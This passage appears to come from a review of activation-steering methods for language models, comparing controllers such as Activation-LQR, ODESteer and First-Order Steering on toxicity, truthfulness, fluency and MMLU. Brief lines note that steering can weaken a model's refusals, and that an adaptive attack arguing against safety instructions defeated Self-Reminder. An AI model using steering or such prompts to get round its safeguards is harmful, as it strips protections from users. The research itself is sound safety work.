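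*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* gives a wider comparison that includes reruns of PID-AcT and ODESteer. It also introduces Setpoint-PID, a PID controller that measures the error in the current activation. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations, then the perplexity of the generated text:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
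|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16 / 8.95 | 5.14 / 6.74 | 3.26 / 8.30 |
| Activation Addition | 1.10 / 11.42 | 0.56 / 12.56 | 0.16 / 10.81 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 / 8.70 | 0.72 / 7.92 | 3.64 / 10.03 |
| PID-AcT | 0.86 / 8.20 | 0.70 / 7.59 | 3.52 / 8.99 |
| ODESteer | 0.58 / 11.62 | 0.70 / 8.72 | 0.68 / 10.82 |
| Setpoint-PID | 0.80 / 11.68 | 0.66 / 8.10 | 0.60 / 8.17 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18 / 12.26 | 0.12 / 8.35 | 0.12 / 9.01 |

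Activation-LQR had the lowest toxicity on all three models, but the remaining differences amount to very few texts. Each method produced 5,000 continuations, so a rate of 0.12 per cent means about six toxic ones. On Qwen-2.5-14B, plain Activation Addition produced about eight. The two methods differed much more in their effect on that model's MMLU accuracy, which Activation Addition lowered from 79 to 61 per cent and Activation-LQR lowered by less than one point.

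In the rerun, PID-AcT showed no advantage over Mean-AcT. It did worse on Gemma-2-2B and about as well on Llama-3-8B, and neither method reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B. Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity on Qwen-2.5-14B to 0.60 per cent, possibly because it measures the error during the run. On the two smaller models, its results hardly differed from those of PID-AcT.

Activation-LQR and Setpoint-PID track the same setpoint, so comparing them shows what planning adds. On the models in the table, planning reduced toxicity by a factor of about four to six. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the two methods' rates were 0.22 and 0.28 per cent, a difference within the variation between runs. Activation-LQR was also somewhat less fluent on the models in the table, with perplexity 3 to 10 per cent higher than Setpoint-PID's. Its largest increase in perplexity over the unsteered model was 37 per cent, on Gemma-2-2B, where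 no other method raised perplexity as much.

Skifstad and colleagues describe perplexity as a blind check that they did not use for tuning, but they write in a caption that they chose each method's best result from those with acceptable perplexity. If the caption is accurate, perplexity is not fully independent evidence that the text stayed fluent.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model could get a perfect truthfulness score by answering "I have no comment" every time, so researchers multiply the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The product can differ from the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. If 60 per cent are truthful and 60 per cent informative, the product is 36 per cent, but the share that are both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

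Zhao and colleagues compared ODESteer with eight other activation methods on four models. The table also gives their results on toxicity, as a score where lower is better:

| Model | Truthfulness product: unsteered | Best other method | ODESteer | Toxicity: unsteered | Best other method | ODESteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.0% | 37.2% | 42.2% | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.188 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 50.4% | 59.9% | 0.215 | 0.127 | 0.109 |
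| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 57.0% | 63.2% | 0.226 | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9% | 68.6% | 70.7% | 0.194 | 0.156 | 0.121 |

ODESteer was best in every row, though it improved truthfulness least on the model that was already most truthful. It reduced fluency moderately. In the toxicity test, it raised perplexity from 18.5 to 21.1 on Mistral-7B and from 16.0 to 16.3 on Falcon-7B. A method that rotates activations came a close second on toxicity for Falcon-7B but raised perplexity to 83.5. RE-Control, which uses a learned value function, reduced toxicity on all four models but barely improved truthfulness on three of them.

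Skifstad and colleagues obtained similar results for ODESteer, which makes this the best-replicated finding in the group. They measured an increase from 46.2 to 62.4 per cent on Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of one of the models in the table. Activation-LQR scored slightly higher there and clearly higher on two other models:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% |
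| Activation Addition | 59.0% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| ODESteer | 63.5% | 62.4% | 71.6% |
| Setpoint-PID | 58.3% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Activation-LQR | 67.8% | 63.6% | 76.3% |

The table omits PID-AcT because its published scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical to the last digit, including the variation between runs. The same is true of the scores for the rescaling variant of Mean-AcT, so someone probably copied a block of results by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues measured truthfulness only as a possible side effect of steering for another purpose.

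Activation-LQR reduced general knowledge more when it was used to increase truthfulness than when it was used to reduce toxicity. In the truthfulness experiments on Qwen-2.5-14B, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8 to 71.7 per cent, while ODESteer lowered it by less than one point. On the 32-billion-parameter model, Activation-LQR raised the truthfulness product from 55.3 to 84.7 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy by 7 points.

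All of these methods move activations toward whatever behaviour the designer chooses, so they can weaken a model's refusals as well as strengthen them.

### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

The toxicity and truthfulness tests compare activation methods only with one another, not with a well-written instruction or a fine-tuned model, so they can't show that steering is the best way to make text less toxic or more truthful.

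AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B toward a large set of concepts and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. They also introduced ReFT-r1, which came closer to these two than most activation methods did. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best tools for detecting a concept but were weaker at producing it. The LiSeCo results showed a similar gap between detecting a concept and controlling it.

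AxBench tested none of the controllers discussed here, and nothing in its user prompts opposed the requested concept. An attacker can write text that argues against a safety instruction, which may explain why Self-Reminder failed against the adaptive attack on Ministral-8B. Prompting is therefore a sensible first choice for controlling style and subject matter, but AxBench doesn't show which approach best resists attacks.

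### First-Order Steering: vectors from trained adapters

Steering can approximate fine-tuning when the changes are small. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors from trained adapters and bounds the error of the approximation.

Suppose an adapter changes a weight matrix W by ΔW. A developer can apply it at any strength s:

W(s) = W + sΔW

At s = 0 this is the original model, and at s = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Let h(x, s) be the activation that a layer produces from input x at strength s. For small s,

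h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The derivative is a vector of the same dimension as the activation. Adding s times this vector to the original model's activation is ordinary Activation Addition. The derivative depends on the input, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one fixed vector. With several adapters, they get one vector for each behaviour and add the vectors.

#### What the error bound says

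The approximation has two sources of error. One is curvature, since the activation may not change in proportion to s. For a vector of strengths s, Taylor's theorem gives

|curvature error| ≤ ½ |s|² Σ_i max‖H_i‖

where H_i contains the second derivatives of the activation's i-th component with respect to the strengths. The maximum runs over all strengths between zero and s. If h(s) = 3 + 2s + s², for example, the adapted layer gives 6 at s = 1 and the steering vector gives 5. At s = 0.5, the values are 4.25 and 4. Halving the strength cuts the curvature error to a quarter.

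The other source of error is averaging the derivative over prompts. If the derivative is 1 for one prompt and 3 for another, the fixed vector uses 2 and is wrong by 1 for both. Kunda and colleagues show that the mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two sampled inputs and Q is the largest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. If the inputs in this example are 0 and 2 and the derivative is 1 + x, then L = 2 and Q = 1. The bound is therefore 2, and the actual mean squared error is 1.

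The two approaches are therefore nearly equivalent when the adapter is weak and acts similarly on every prompt. They differ most when the adapter's effect depends on the prompt. Suppose fine-tuning trains a model to add a warning only when it answers medical questions. The derivative is large for those questions and close to zero for others, but the averaged vector pushes every answer a little toward a warning. Reducing s doesn't solve this, because it weakens the wanted and unwanted effects equally.

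The bound applies only to the activation after one layer. It doesn't limit how the difference affects the rest of the model, so it doesn't guarantee that the steered model will produce the same text as the fine-tuned one.

#### How much of the adapter's effect survives

Kunda and colleagues trained adapters on about 10,000 synthetic examples each for three styles of answer: laboured analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They then asked three models for every combination of the styles, and a classifier checked whether each requested style appeared. HeRD-Merging is their own way of combining adapters, with extra terms that reduce the curvature in the error bound. The figures are averages over the three models:

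| Method | Requested style present |
|---|---|
| Merged adapters, all layers | 79.9% |
| First-Order Steering with HeRD-Merging, one layer | 46.4% |
| First-Order Steering with simple sums of adapters, one layer | 42.6% |
| Rescaling variant of Mean-AcT, one layer | 30.3% |
| Difference-of-means vectors, one layer | 27.4% |
| ODESteer, one layer | 23.2% |
| RE-Control, one layer | 12.9% |

The gap between 79.9 and 46.4 per cent reflects more than the approximation error, because the adapters acted at every layer and the vectors at only one. Kunda and colleagues chose a single layer because the older steering methods damage the text when applied to too many layers. Steering reproduced laboured analogies least well, at 19.8 per cent compared with 74.8 per cent for adapters. For bullet points, the figures were 65.9 and 94.4 per cent.

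First-Order Steering's advantage over other steering methods came mainly from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on which it reached 64.7 per cent and the best older method reached 25.4 per cent. The figures were 42.5 and 39.2 per cent on Mistral-7B, and 32.0 and 31.3 per cent on Gemma-4-E2B.

ODESteer's low average should also be read with caution. It was the best of the older methods on Mistral-7B, which Zhao and colleagues had used in their own tests, but scored only 9.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which they had not tested. Kunda and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, and ODESteer's path length varies several-fold between models, so settings from one model may be wrong for another. Having to tune ODESteer for each new model would still be a practical weakness.

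First-Order Steering requires the developer to train the adapters first, so it doesn't save the work of fine-tuning. Its benefit is that the resulting vectors are easy to combine, adjust and switch off.

### The four approaches side by side

| | Prompting | Fixed steering vector | Feedback controller | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | Lasts while the instruction is in the context | Lasts while the code adds the vector | Lasts while the controller runs | Stays in the weights or adapter |
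| Access needed | Text input only | Internal activations | Internal activations, and the layers' Jacobians for LQR | Weights, or a service that trains them |
| Data | None, or a few examples | From two prompts to thousands of texts | From hundreds of labelled texts to millions of labelled activations | About 10,000 examples per style in First-Order Steering |
| Running cost | Extra tokens in every prompt | One vector addition per steered layer | From a short formula to 100 gradient steps per token | None after merging the adapter into the weights |
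| Side effects in these tests | More refusals; worse arithmetic on Llama2-7B | Worse arithmetic or general knowledge on several models | Higher perplexity; more refusals at high strength | Small changes with Circuit Breaker, apart from more refusals on Gemma-2-9B |
| Type of guarantee | Statistical, from sampled outputs | Exact removal of one direction with Directional Ablation; otherwise statistical | Bounds on an activation or a probe's score, under stated assumptions | Statistical, from sampled outputs |

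The statistical guarantee in the table is the kind that GenCtrl provides, and it is available for all four approaches because it only requires sampling and scoring the finished text. The proofs for activation controllers don't extend to the text, so a developer who cares only about what the model writes gets the same kind of assurance from a well-tested prompt as from a well-tested controller.

Controllers have a clearer advantage when the correction should depend on the text, because BarrierSteer and LiSeCo leave acceptable activations unchanged. Controllers are also easier to adjust than a fine-tuned model. A developer using Tran and colleagues' method can change α while the model is in service, but may have to retrain a fine-tuned model to make it refuse less.

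The approaches can also be combined. BarrierSteer's tests used models already trained to refuse harmful requests, so its results measure what a controller adds to fine-tuning, not what it achieves alone. The comparison doesn't include BarrierSteer with Self-Reminder, although the two act in different places and a developer could easily use both.

### Model size and deployment

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. BarrierSteer's largest model had 9 billion and ODESteer's had 8 billion. Skifstad and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model and ran limited tests at 70 billion. They report that computing the Jacobians takes a lot of graphics memory, and they leave automatic tuning of λ and the cost weights Q and R to future work.

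None of the papers on these five methods reports a deployment. The closest evidence from practice comes from classifiers that read the hidden states of frontier models. Tran and colleagues cite work reporting promising results for these classifiers in production-grade settings. They can flag or block an answer, but they don't correct the activation. Tran and colleagues list scaling BarrierSteer to frontier models as future work.
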